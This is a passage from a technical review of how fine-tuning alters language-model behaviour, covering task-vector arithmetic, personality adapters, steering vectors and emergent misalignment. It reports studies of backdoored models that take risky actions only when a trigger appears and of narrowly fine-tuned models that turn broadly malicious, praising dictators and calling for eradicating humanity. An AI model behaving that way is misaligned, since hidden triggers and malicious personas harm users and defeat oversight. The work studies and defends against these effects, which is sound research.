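*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) applied the method to DPO. Erdogan trained one vector for helpfulness and one for verbosity on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then kept the helpfulness vector at full strength while raising the scale of the verbosity vector from 0 to 5. The model suddenly lost much of its helpfulness at some combinations of ordinary DPO vectors, while its scores changed smoothly with tangent-space vectors. So the ordinary vectors did not combine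 reliably at large scales, even though they were nearly at right angles in most layers.

Even within a single task vector, the effects of changes to different layers may not simply add up. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on number theory problems. Adding the task vector to all 34 layers raised the model's accuracy only from 29.6% to 30.0%, while adding it to 14 selected layers raised accuracy to 39.4%. Either the changes to the other 20 layers lowered accuracy or the layers interacted.

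Weight disentanglement is also poor evidence for displacement, even where it holds perfectly. On the inputs of task 1, the pretrained model and the same model with τ₂ added give identical outputs. Adding τ₁ will therefore have the same effect on both, but only because they already behaved the same on those inputs. The retention slope measures what happens to an initial difference, so it can't be estimated from two models that start with none.

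Dispositions usually overlap, unlike these image tasks. A single request for advice can reveal both how agreeable and how anxious a model is. Because both vectors affect the response to such a prompt, the two traits can combine only if their effects add.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this kind of additivity. The researchers mixed the weights of two models fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained model. At each layer, the mixed model's activations were close to the same mixture of the two fine-tuned models' activations. This held for inputs from either task. However, the mixtures all lay between the two models, and adding two task vectors at full strength produces a model outside that range.

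### When two tasks conflict

The effect of adding a task vector also depends on how the tasks are related. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved conditions for success in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to decide whether a certain pattern or its opposite occurs more often in the input. The correlation α between two tasks' patterns is 1 if they are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. The edited model has weights θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

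This model performs both tasks well if α is at least 0 and

λ ≥ 1 − α + β,

where β is a small constant. The scale cannot be too large, because the possible error on task 1 grows in proportion to |λ|β. Unrelated tasks need the second vector at about full strength. Closely related tasks need less of it, because τ₁ has already taught the model most of task 2. If the tasks conflict, no value of λ gives a low error on both.

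Removing task 2 while keeping task 1 has nearly the reverse requirements. For unrelated tasks, any λ of 0 or below works, within the size limit. For conflicting tasks, a moderately negative λ works. For related tasks, removal is possible only if the correlation is not too strong.

Li and colleagues also trained image models to tell odd digits from even ones, using colour to control how the tasks were related. In related tasks, the same colour tended to mark odd digits in both datasets, while in conflicting tasks the colours were reversed. The table gives the accuracy at the best scale they found for each purpose.

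| Relation between tasks | Goal | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Learn both | 1.4 | 92% | 88% |
| Unrelated | Remove task 2 | −0.6 | 95% | 50% |
| Related | Learn both | 0.2 | 96% | 92% |
| Related | Remove task 2 | 0 | 95% | 91% |
| Conflicting | Learn both | 0.6 | 80% | 63% |
| Conflicting | Remove task 2 | −1.0 | 94% | 5% |

For the unrelated tasks, removal left accuracy on task 2 at chance. For the conflicting tasks, accuracy fell to 5%. The model almost always gave the wrong answer because it had learned to rely on colour, and the colours in task 2 were reversed. Subtracting a disposition could similarly produce its opposite instead of a neutral model. The results for related tasks suggest that it will be hard to subtract an unwanted trait without damaging a wanted one that is closely related to it.

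A further theorem, which helps explain why analogies work, shows that a weighted sum of task vectors can solve a new task if the new task's pattern overlaps enough with those of the original tasks. In one experiment with coloured digits, the best single vector gave 88.1% accuracy on a new task. Adding that vector at a scale of 1.2 and subtracting a conflicting task's vector at a scale of 0.6 raised accuracy to 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from fine-tuning on the new task.

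In the proofs, the starting weights θ₀ are small random numbers, so the model has no established disposition before fine-tuning. The theorems therefore describe how weight changes combine around one such set of starting weights. They do not cover two models that already behave differently.

### Arithmetic with personality traits

*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim) applied the same method to dispositions, subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of models fine-tuned to show particular personality traits. *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, it trained one LoRA adapter to amplify the trait and another to suppress it. The product BA in a LoRA is already a weight difference, so each adapter is a task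 vector.

Training had two stages. The first used DPO on pairs of responses, both written by a separate teacher model, to favour answers that showed the intended personality. The second used SFT on text in which the model reflected on itself or talked to itself in character. The researchers tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They evaluated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most fully, using a language model to score each trait from −4 to 4.

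Each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other, and the effect mostly increased with the adapter's scale. The effect remained when the researchers compressed the adapters to rank 1, the simplest possible weight change in each matrix. The reduction in openness also lasted through 15-turn conversations.

Gemma-3-27B-IT often expresses frustration when given puzzles it can't solve. Subtracting the adapter that amplifies neuroticism reduced this frustration about as much as adding the separately trained suppressor, and subtracting the suppressor acted much like adding the amplifier. Training in opposite directions from the same starting model therefore produced roughly opposite effects. This is consistent with two constant shifts of equal size, but also with pulls toward two targets equally far from the starting model.

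Combined adapters worked best on the traits they targeted. When a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier were both added to Llama, each of those two traits scored close to its level with its own adapter alone. The other three traits were harder to predict. The limits of the scale may have contributed, because Llama's openness started at 2 and could rise only 2 points but fall 6.

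An unsigned follow-up project got less clear-cut results when it repeated the single-trait test in four ways. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports that the intended trait moved most in only 7 or 8 of the 10 cases each time. A draft from the same project, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), states that the behavioural effects of mixtures are not additive. Neither is a finished paper, but their disagreement with the earlier results is a reason not to treat additivity as established for traits in general.

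The safety effects of combined adapters were also hard to predict from their separate effects. Baines and colleagues tested Llama on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With the agreeableness amplifier, the model complied with fewer jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests. The conscientiousness amplifier alone had little effect on how it handled harmless requests. Combining the two reduced harmful compliance with little increase in needless refusals, whereas adding their separate effects would predict too many refusals. The researchers also rescaled the adapters in the combination, which may account for part of the improvement.

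Large changes damaged the model's abilities. The researchers added five adapters to Llama at random scales and measured its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score probably fell little while the scales summed to about 2 or less, but a loss became much more likely beyond that. Larger models tolerated bigger changes. A decline in ability can also distort measurements of a trait, because a model that no longer answers coherently may score differently for reasons unrelated to its personality.

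### What the control adapter changed

The researchers also trained a control adapter with the same procedure but with instructions not to vary any of the five traits. This adapter still changed how often the model mistakenly apologised when a user objected to a correct answer, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. It also affected Gemma's frustration.

One explanation is that every adapter contains a component t for its own trait and a component c that the training procedure adds to all adapters. An amplifier is then t + c, while a perfectly matched suppressor is −t + c. Subtracting the amplifier gives −t − c, which differs from the suppressor by 2c. A sum of five adapters contains c five times.

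This can matter a lot even if c is small in each adapter. According to *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)*, the SFT stage added a shared direction that accounted for 15% of each adapter's squared length and made the model speak about itself in character when it should have been advising the user. When adapters are added, the shared direction builds up because it is the same in each one, while the trait components point in partly different directions. If the other 85% of each adapter is at right angles to the shared direction and to the corresponding parts of the other adapters, adding five adapters raises the shared direction to 47% of the sum's squared length (3.75 out of 8).

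The simplest correction is to subtract the control adapter from each trait adapter before combining the trait adapters. This would remove c exactly if the procedure had the same side effects for every trait. But an instruction to keep all five traits steady may itself teach the model something, so the control adapter is only an estimate of c.

### Moving an adapter to a different model

Baines and colleagues also tested the adapters on models other than the one they had trained. They made a series of starting models by mixing the weights of the base model with those of its instruction-tuned version, which developers have trained to act as an assistant:

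θ(s) = θ_base + s(θ_instruct − θ_base).

Here s = 0 gives the base model and s = 1 gives the instruction-tuned model, on which all the adapters were trained. The adapters still worked at s = 0.25, only a quarter of the way from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. Below that, the results deteriorated, possibly because the adapters stopped working or because the models could not answer the multiple-choice questionnaire properly.

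This is a more useful test than adding an adapter back to its own starting model, since the weights differ and the behaviour probably does too. It suggests that the adapters don't depend on the full set of changes made by instruction tuning. But displacement requires an equal shift in every model, and an adapter can work on all the models in the series without producing one.

The models in the series also differ in how far each has become an assistant, not directly in personality. The researchers left open whether an adapter would work cleanly on a model that earlier fine-tuning had given a very different persona. That case would be closer to the comparison between Models A and B, whose starting dispositions are far apart.

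### From finished changes to training

Let τ(θ) be the weight change that a given training procedure produces when it starts from weights θ. Adding τ(θ₀) to θ₀ gives the fine-tuned model by definition:

θ₀ + [θ_ft − θ₀] = θ_ft.

This is true whether training shifts dispositions by a fixed amount or pulls them toward a target, so it isn't evidence for either. Only transplanting, combining or negating the vector tests it in a way it could fail.

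A successful transplant shows that τ(θ₀) has a similar effect on another model, θ₁. But displacement is a claim about what happens when θ₁ is trained directly, which produces τ(θ₁), and the two weight changes can be very different. In the earlier example of attraction, training lowers Model A from 20% to 7% and Model B from 80% to 13%. If a saved weight change always shifts log-odds by the same amount, adding Model A's weight change to Model B lowers its rate only to 54%. The transplant works as arithmetic predicts, even though training closes three-quarters of the distance to a target.

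The linear approximation gives a less contrived example. In this approximation, a given weight change has the same effect on any two models with the same gradients. Full training under squared loss still erases the models' differences on the training prompts, because the model with larger errors receives a larger weight change. The effects of weight changes can therefore be perfectly additive even when training pulls models all the way to a target.

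A failed transplant would not rule out displacement either. Two models with different pretraining may store the same behaviour in different places, so a weight change from one could be useless or damaging in the other, even if the same training data would shift both models' dispositions equally. Transplants are therefore most informative between models derived from the same pretrained model.

The missing experiment is to train a new adapter on each model and compare it with the transplanted one. The work on borrowed logits described earlier made this comparison for arithmetic problems, and direct training improved the largest model much more than the borrowed shift did. For dispositions, the series of mixtures between base and instruction-tuned models would be a practical place to start, provided that the trait varies enough across the series. If the new adapters are trained to suppress neuroticism,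 they should all reduce it by the same amount in log-odds under displacement, but under attraction they should reduce it most in the models that start with the most. The transplanted adapter, if it acts additively, should shift every model equally in either case.

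## When fine-tuning acts like a constant vector added to activations

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only by changing its activations. When all the training data concern one narrow subject, much of that change can be nearly the same vector for every prompt, and adding this vector to the original model's activations often reproduces most of the effect of fine-tuning. Finding such a vector in one model does not establish displacement, which requires the shift to be the same across different starting models.

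### Extracting and applying a steering vector

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes finding a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging the difference over many such pairs makes the vector more reliable. Researchers can also train a vector by gradient descent with all the weights frozen, or run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and average the difference in activations.

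If h is the original activation at a chosen layer, v the vector and α the chosen strength, steering replaces h with

h + αv.

Xu and colleagues compare steering with LoRA. A linear layer computes Wh + c, where h is the input and c is a fixed vector called the bias. Steering changes only c, so it adds the same vector for every input. LoRA adds BAh, which depends on h. At rank 1, B is a single column and Ah is a single number. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a rank-1 adapter always adds a multiple of B, but the multiple varies with the input.

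Activation shifts that depend on the input can reproduce any fine-tuned model, because one can define the shift as the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained shifts that were functions of the activations and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, with 0.04% as many trainable parameters. The claim that one fixed vector is sometimes enough is more surprising, because that vector is the same for every input.

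### A LoRA that adds nearly one vector

The main evidence comes from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information scattered across its training examples to answer quite different questions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four such tasks:

- **Risk:** the model learns to choose the risky option, or the safe one, in many scenarios. The test asks whether it can describe its own attitude to risk.
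- **Functions:** the model predicts the outputs of a function with a meaningless codename. The test asks it to describe the function.
- **Locations:** the model learns distances and directions from a city with a codename. The test asks which city it is.
- **Backdoor:** the model learns to choose the risky option only when the prompt contains a trigger. The test asks whether it has a backdoor.

The experiments used rank-64 LoRA adapters, either in every layer or in only one. The single-layer adapter changed only the final matrix of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token separately, so it was easy to see what the adapter added. On the risk task, an adapter in layer 22 worked as well as adapters in every layer. On the function and location tasks, adapters in every layer almost completely failed the test, while a single-layer adapter had some success,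 probably because it overfitted less.

The researchers then recorded the vector that the single-layer adapter added at 40 token positions, 20 from the end of a training example and 20 from the end of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They compared every pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The absolute values were almost always close to 1, so the vectors lay along nearly the same line, even though an adapter of rank 64 could have used 64 independent directions. However, this doesn't show that the adapter added the same vector everywhere, because absolute values treat opposite vectors as parallel and cosine similarity ignores length.

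A more demanding test is to replace the adapter with a single vector. Wang and colleagues averaged the directions at the 20 positions in the training example, then set the vector's length to the adapter's average output along that averaged direction. For the function 3x + 2, adding this vector at early layers of the original model produced out-of-context reasoning, but the results varied more than the adapter's and generalised less well. The vector from the model trained to be safe was partly interpretable, as the tokens it promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages.

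They also trained vectors from random starting points. These matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except the backdoor one. Beckmann and Butlin argue that if such a vector lies along a direction the model already uses, then fine-tuning that adds it is literally steering. But the researchers added these constant vectors only at certain positions. For functions and locations, they added them at the codename, and for risk, at the last token before the answer.

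### Different vectors, conditional behaviour

Fine-tuning can produce the same behaviour through very different vectors. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function five times with different random seeds, and the five vectors had low similarity to one another. They were also very different from the obvious candidate, the activations for the real function minus those for its codename. The behaviour varied much less between these runs than the vectors did, so even two copies of one model may not receive the same displacement in activation space.

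In the backdoor task, a fixed vector, always added at the last token, made the model choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe option when it was absent. Accuracy on new examples was close to 100%.

Attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, probably explains this. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The better the match, the more information it retrieves from that position. A constant vector can change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. The model then retrieves information that favours risk, but only if the trigger is in the prompt. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the last token's original queries in every layer. The same shift in activations can therefore change behaviour greatly on one prompt and hardly at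 all on another.

Neither the vector nor the LoRA adapter enabled the model to report its backdoor. Both did worse on that test than the original model, so the vector's failure doesn't show that it is more limited than the adapter.

### Where one vector falls short

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended these experiments to two more behaviours, writing insecure code and playing a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. The researchers tested whether the models could describe what they had learned to do. The table gives the percentage of self-aware answers.

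| Method | Risky decisions | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A single vector recovered most of the effect, but the larger adapter kept an advantage in the word game. The close match between the rank-1 adapter and its extracted vector is less impressive than the earlier result, because a rank-1 adapter can write along only one direction. The match suggests only that variation in how strongly the adapter writes along that direction mattered little.

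Vectors from either the risky-decisions task or the insecure-code task produced only 10% to 22% self-aware answers on the other, which suggests that the two kinds of self-awareness are separate. The two tasks' vectors were also nearly at right angles, but that is weak evidence because vectors for a single task can differ a lot between seeds.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tried a harder problem, mathematical reasoning. They froze the model and trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the required format. For comparison, they trained rank-4 LoRA adapters and all the model's weights the same way. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on problems from the same set.

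| Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors achieved most of the improvement. In the first three models, they fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning, and LoRA closed between half and five-sixths of that gap. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds for each input. In the instruction-tuned Llama, however, the vectors did slightly better than LoRA. On the harder MATH problems, both methods sometimes beat full fine-tuning, perhaps because training fewer parameters reduces overfitting.

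### Traces of the training subject in unrelated text

If narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector, that vector should be detectable in the model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game with a hidden word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

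The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To translate the average difference into words, they used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a special prompt and records the tokens that the model predicts. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject.

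Adding a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model made the subject of its training obvious. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks instead. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general training subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the results identified it in 39%.

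Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant vector is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making text about baking more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the vector with the original model's component. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the training documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, but not the Gemma model, where replacing other directions also caused disruption.

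Mixing unrelated web documents into the training data weakened the trace substantially, even at one for every ten training documents. At two for every training document, steering with the difference had almost no effect in any of three models. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A constant vector may therefore describe fine-tuning on the narrow datasets researchers like to study much better than the broad fine-tuning developers use to make assistants.

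### How the shift varies between prompts

Fine-tuning can produce an average change in activations even if the change differs for every prompt, so Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined prompts individually in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code and measured how activations changed on training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

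Adding the average shift from the training prompts usually moved test activations in the middle layer closer to those of the fine-tuned model, so part of the change was common to all prompts. But reconstructing the shifts at the last token of the test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 required 128 directions in addition to the average. The more a test prompt's original activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more its shift resembled the training shifts. In the middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be reconstructed, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. The linear approximation described earlier predicts a similar pattern.

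For broadly trained assistants, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured the size of the change on each prompt. They split every layer's output into two parts,

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Pₗ(xₗ) + Fₗ(xₗ).

Here xₗ is the activation entering layer l of the fine-tuned model, Pₗ is what the pretrained layer would add to it, and Fₗ is the rest of what the fine-tuned layer adds. Any fine-tuned model can be split exactly this way if its pretrained version is available, so the split is not evidence that fine-tuning shifts dispositions by a fixed amount. Researchers can use the split to scale F up or down. In Llama 2 13B, increasing F by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

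Tuning Contribution (TuCo) is the size of the summed F terms at the last token, divided by the combined sizes of the summed P and F terms. In eight of nine models, a random chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time. TuCo also fell when harmful requests contained jailbreaks. Because TuCo is a ratio, a larger P could explain some of these differences, but they are still hard to reconcile with fine-tuning adding the same vector to the activations for every input.

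Even a constant vector can have uneven effects on behaviour as it is scaled up. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, and the fine-tuned model gave coherent, harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in a safety test. They then added the average change in activations from fine-tuning to the original model's activations. At its original size, the vector produced such answers to 0.3% of requests. At 2.5 times that size, the figure was 37.4%, and at five times, it was zero because the output had become incoherent.

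The weak result at natural size suggests that the average leaves out something important. But the comparison isn't exact, because the researchers steered only a few layers and stopped after the first few tokens of each answer. Minder and colleagues also scaled up their vectors by the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. Their steering results therefore identify the direction of the change but don't show that it has the same effect at its natural size.

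### Why one starting model cannot reveal a target

Suppose that fine-tuning did add a perfectly constant vector, and that each unit of its length lowered the log-odds of a bad behaviour by 1 in every model. This would still not establish displacement, because training also has to determine the length. If SFT continues until the log-odds x reach a target T, the length is

s = x − T.

With the target T at −3, as in the earlier examples, Model A starts at −1.39 and needs a vector of length 1.61, while Model B starts at 1.39 and needs one of length 4.39. Both vectors point in the same direction, are constant across prompts, and have exactly additive effects in log-odds. Yet training has moved both models to the same disposition, which is complete attraction.

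A researcher who trained only Model A would measure a length of 1.61, which a fixed shift and a pull toward a target would explain equally well. Measuring Model A's vector on more prompts or at more tokens would not distinguish the two, because the model's starting disposition would be the same every time. Saving the vector at intervals during training might show it growing more slowly as it approached a target, but a declining learning rate would also slow its growth.

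In the reasoning experiments, training that could only add constant vectors removed most of the initial difference between two starting models. Sinii and colleagues trained separate vectors for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, raising GSM8K accuracy from 1.1% to 70.4% for the base model and from 66.0% to 87.2% for the instruction-tuned one. The gap in log-odds shrank from 5.18 to 1.06, a retention slope of about 0.2. However, accuracy is a capability rather than a disposition, and the base model's low initial score may partly reflect failure to use the required answer format.

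A more direct test would be to train a separate vector for each of several versions of one model that have different dispositions. But random seeds can change a vector's direction a lot, so the researcher should either fix the direction and train only the length, or compare the vectors by their effects on behaviour.

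## Whether narrow training moves a model toward an existing character

Training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. A popular explanation is that the model already represents malicious characters, and the new data pull its behaviour toward one of them. Experiments support part of this explanation, because harmful training often uses directions in activation space that the model already had. But the result also depends on the format of the data, the training method and the layers that training changes, so narrow training doesn't lead every model to the same malicious character.

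### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model praised dictators, recommended crimes and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. Other groups have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

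Most studies use another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the rate in the original study was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48.

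### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with their persona selection model, in which training examples are evidence about the assistant's character. Pretraining produces a distribution over possible characters, and each later example makes the characters likely to respond that way more probable. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code raises the probability of all three traits. The example is not evidence of malice if the user asked for flawed code.

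Training leaves a model with a distribution over characters, so the prompt still affects which one appears. Marks and colleagues mention a model trained to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

Bayes' rule makes the update precise. If O is the odds of a character before training, the odds after n independent examples are

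O' = O × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Each L is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the response is from that character than from the alternatives. The examples therefore add the same amount to the character's log-odds whatever its initial probability, so the change is a displacement.

Suppose the odds of a malicious character are 1:99 in Model C and 1:9 in Model D. Training on ten examples that each double the odds multiplies them by 1,024. The probability of the malicious character rises to 91% in Model C (1,024:99) and 99% in Model D (1,024:9). The gap in log-odds between the models stays at 2.40.

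However, the models' behaviour converges. In the table, the malicious character is assumed to give harmful answers to 60% of prompts, and any other character is assumed to do so for 1%.

| Examples | Probability of malicious character, C and D | Harmful answers, C and D | Gap in log-odds of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% and 10% | 1.6% and 6.9% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 24% and 78% | 15% and 47% | 1.58 |
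| 10 | 91% and 99% | 55% and 59% | 0.19 |

After ten examples, the retention slope is 1 for the character and about 0.13 for the behaviour, so fine-tuning shifts the character by a fixed amount but pulls the behaviour toward a target. The rate of harmful answers approaches 60%, the malicious character's own rate. After only five examples, the gap in behaviour has not yet begun to shrink.

Gradient descent may not follow Bayes' rule, though. Let p be the probability of the malicious character, and suppose training could adjust its log-odds directly. If each response is twice as likely from that character as from the others, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to those log-odds is

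p(1 − p)/(1 + p).

This is about 0.010 for Model C and 0.082 for Model D. The first small step would therefore move Model D eight times as far, and the gap between the models would widen. The gap would shrink only later, once Model D had little left to learn. Real models don't store the probability of a character as a single number, so both calculations are only guides.

The examples must also be independent pieces of evidence. Ten pieces of bad medical advice may suggest only that the assistant is bad at medicine, while bad advice in several fields is stronger evidence about its character. To test this, Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four domains. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one domain, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.15). Nadaf also used a more sensitive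 measure, the log-probabilities of fixed answers. Combining domains had an extra effect when misaligned answers were measured on their own, but the effect reversed when they were measured relative to aligned answers.

### Directions that go with a trait

If training selects among existing characters, it should move activations along directions the model already uses to represent those characters. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, tested this for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. For each trait, they extracted a steering vector, which they called a persona vector, using opposing system prompts, such as ones asking the model to be evil or to be kind. They then fine-tuned models on many datasets and measured how far each model moved along each vector. This movement correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait (0.76 to 0.97).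 Correlations with the vectors of other traits were lower but often substantial (0.34 to 0.86), which suggests that bad traits tend to change together. Chen and colleagues also added persona vectors during training to prevent unwanted changes, which a later section discusses.

Marks and colleagues note that the same vectors account for changes caused by prompts and by training, as one would expect if training selects characters much as a prompt does. They also cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment increased when this feature was strengthened and decreased when it was weakened. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

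Different harmful datasets can also have similar effects on activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. The resulting directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 across models trained on different datasets. Removing one model's direction from another model also reduced the second model's misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises later work in which Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaving only on the training subject, and fits the data better. That would explain why training on narrow data tends to produce general misalignment.

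This agreement seems to depend on how the datasets are written. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from models trained on code, ordinary chat and requests for advice. They also rewrote some of the chat and advice data as code without changing its content.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
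| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The comparison doesn't include a random direction, so the increase might come from disturbing the model in general. The low similarities may also partly reflect differences in what the models' answers contain, since the directions come from those answers. Still, if harmful training always strengthened one malicious character, the format of the data should have made less difference.

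### A subspace that exists before the harmful training

Soligo and colleagues found their directions in models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran each response through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find the four most important directions in each of four domains. Each set of four directions defines a subspace, and the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones less than 0.001.

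Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the part of its activations that lay in the subspace. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. In the reverse experiment, Nadaf steered the original model along the subspace without fine-tuning it. As the steering strength increased, misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Steering with a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

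These results are good evidence that harmful training uses something already in the model, but weaker evidence that it uses a malicious character. With the subspace removed, the model didn't learn the harmful advice either, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character. The subspace also came from an instruction-tuned model, and earlier alignment training may have helped create it. Removing the subspace after the harmful training reduced misalignment by only about a third.

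The experiments also don't show that the character is an endpoint. Fine-tuning brought the model to 27.7%, but steering moved it well past that. The direction existed before fine-tuning, and something else, such as the amount of training, must have determined how far the model moved along it.

Nadaf also tested whether the apparent intent behind the data matters, as the persona selection model implies. The first training step on insecure code raised the log-probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, more than the first step on the same code presented as educational. But the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. By the end of training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. At this scale, the models did not show the contrast that first suggested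 that emergent misalignment was an inference about intent.

### Training method and model size

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. They also measured the cosine similarity between the change in activations and the direction of a misaligned persona. It was 0.17 for rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona. Since the starting model and the data were the same, the data alone cannot have determined the target.

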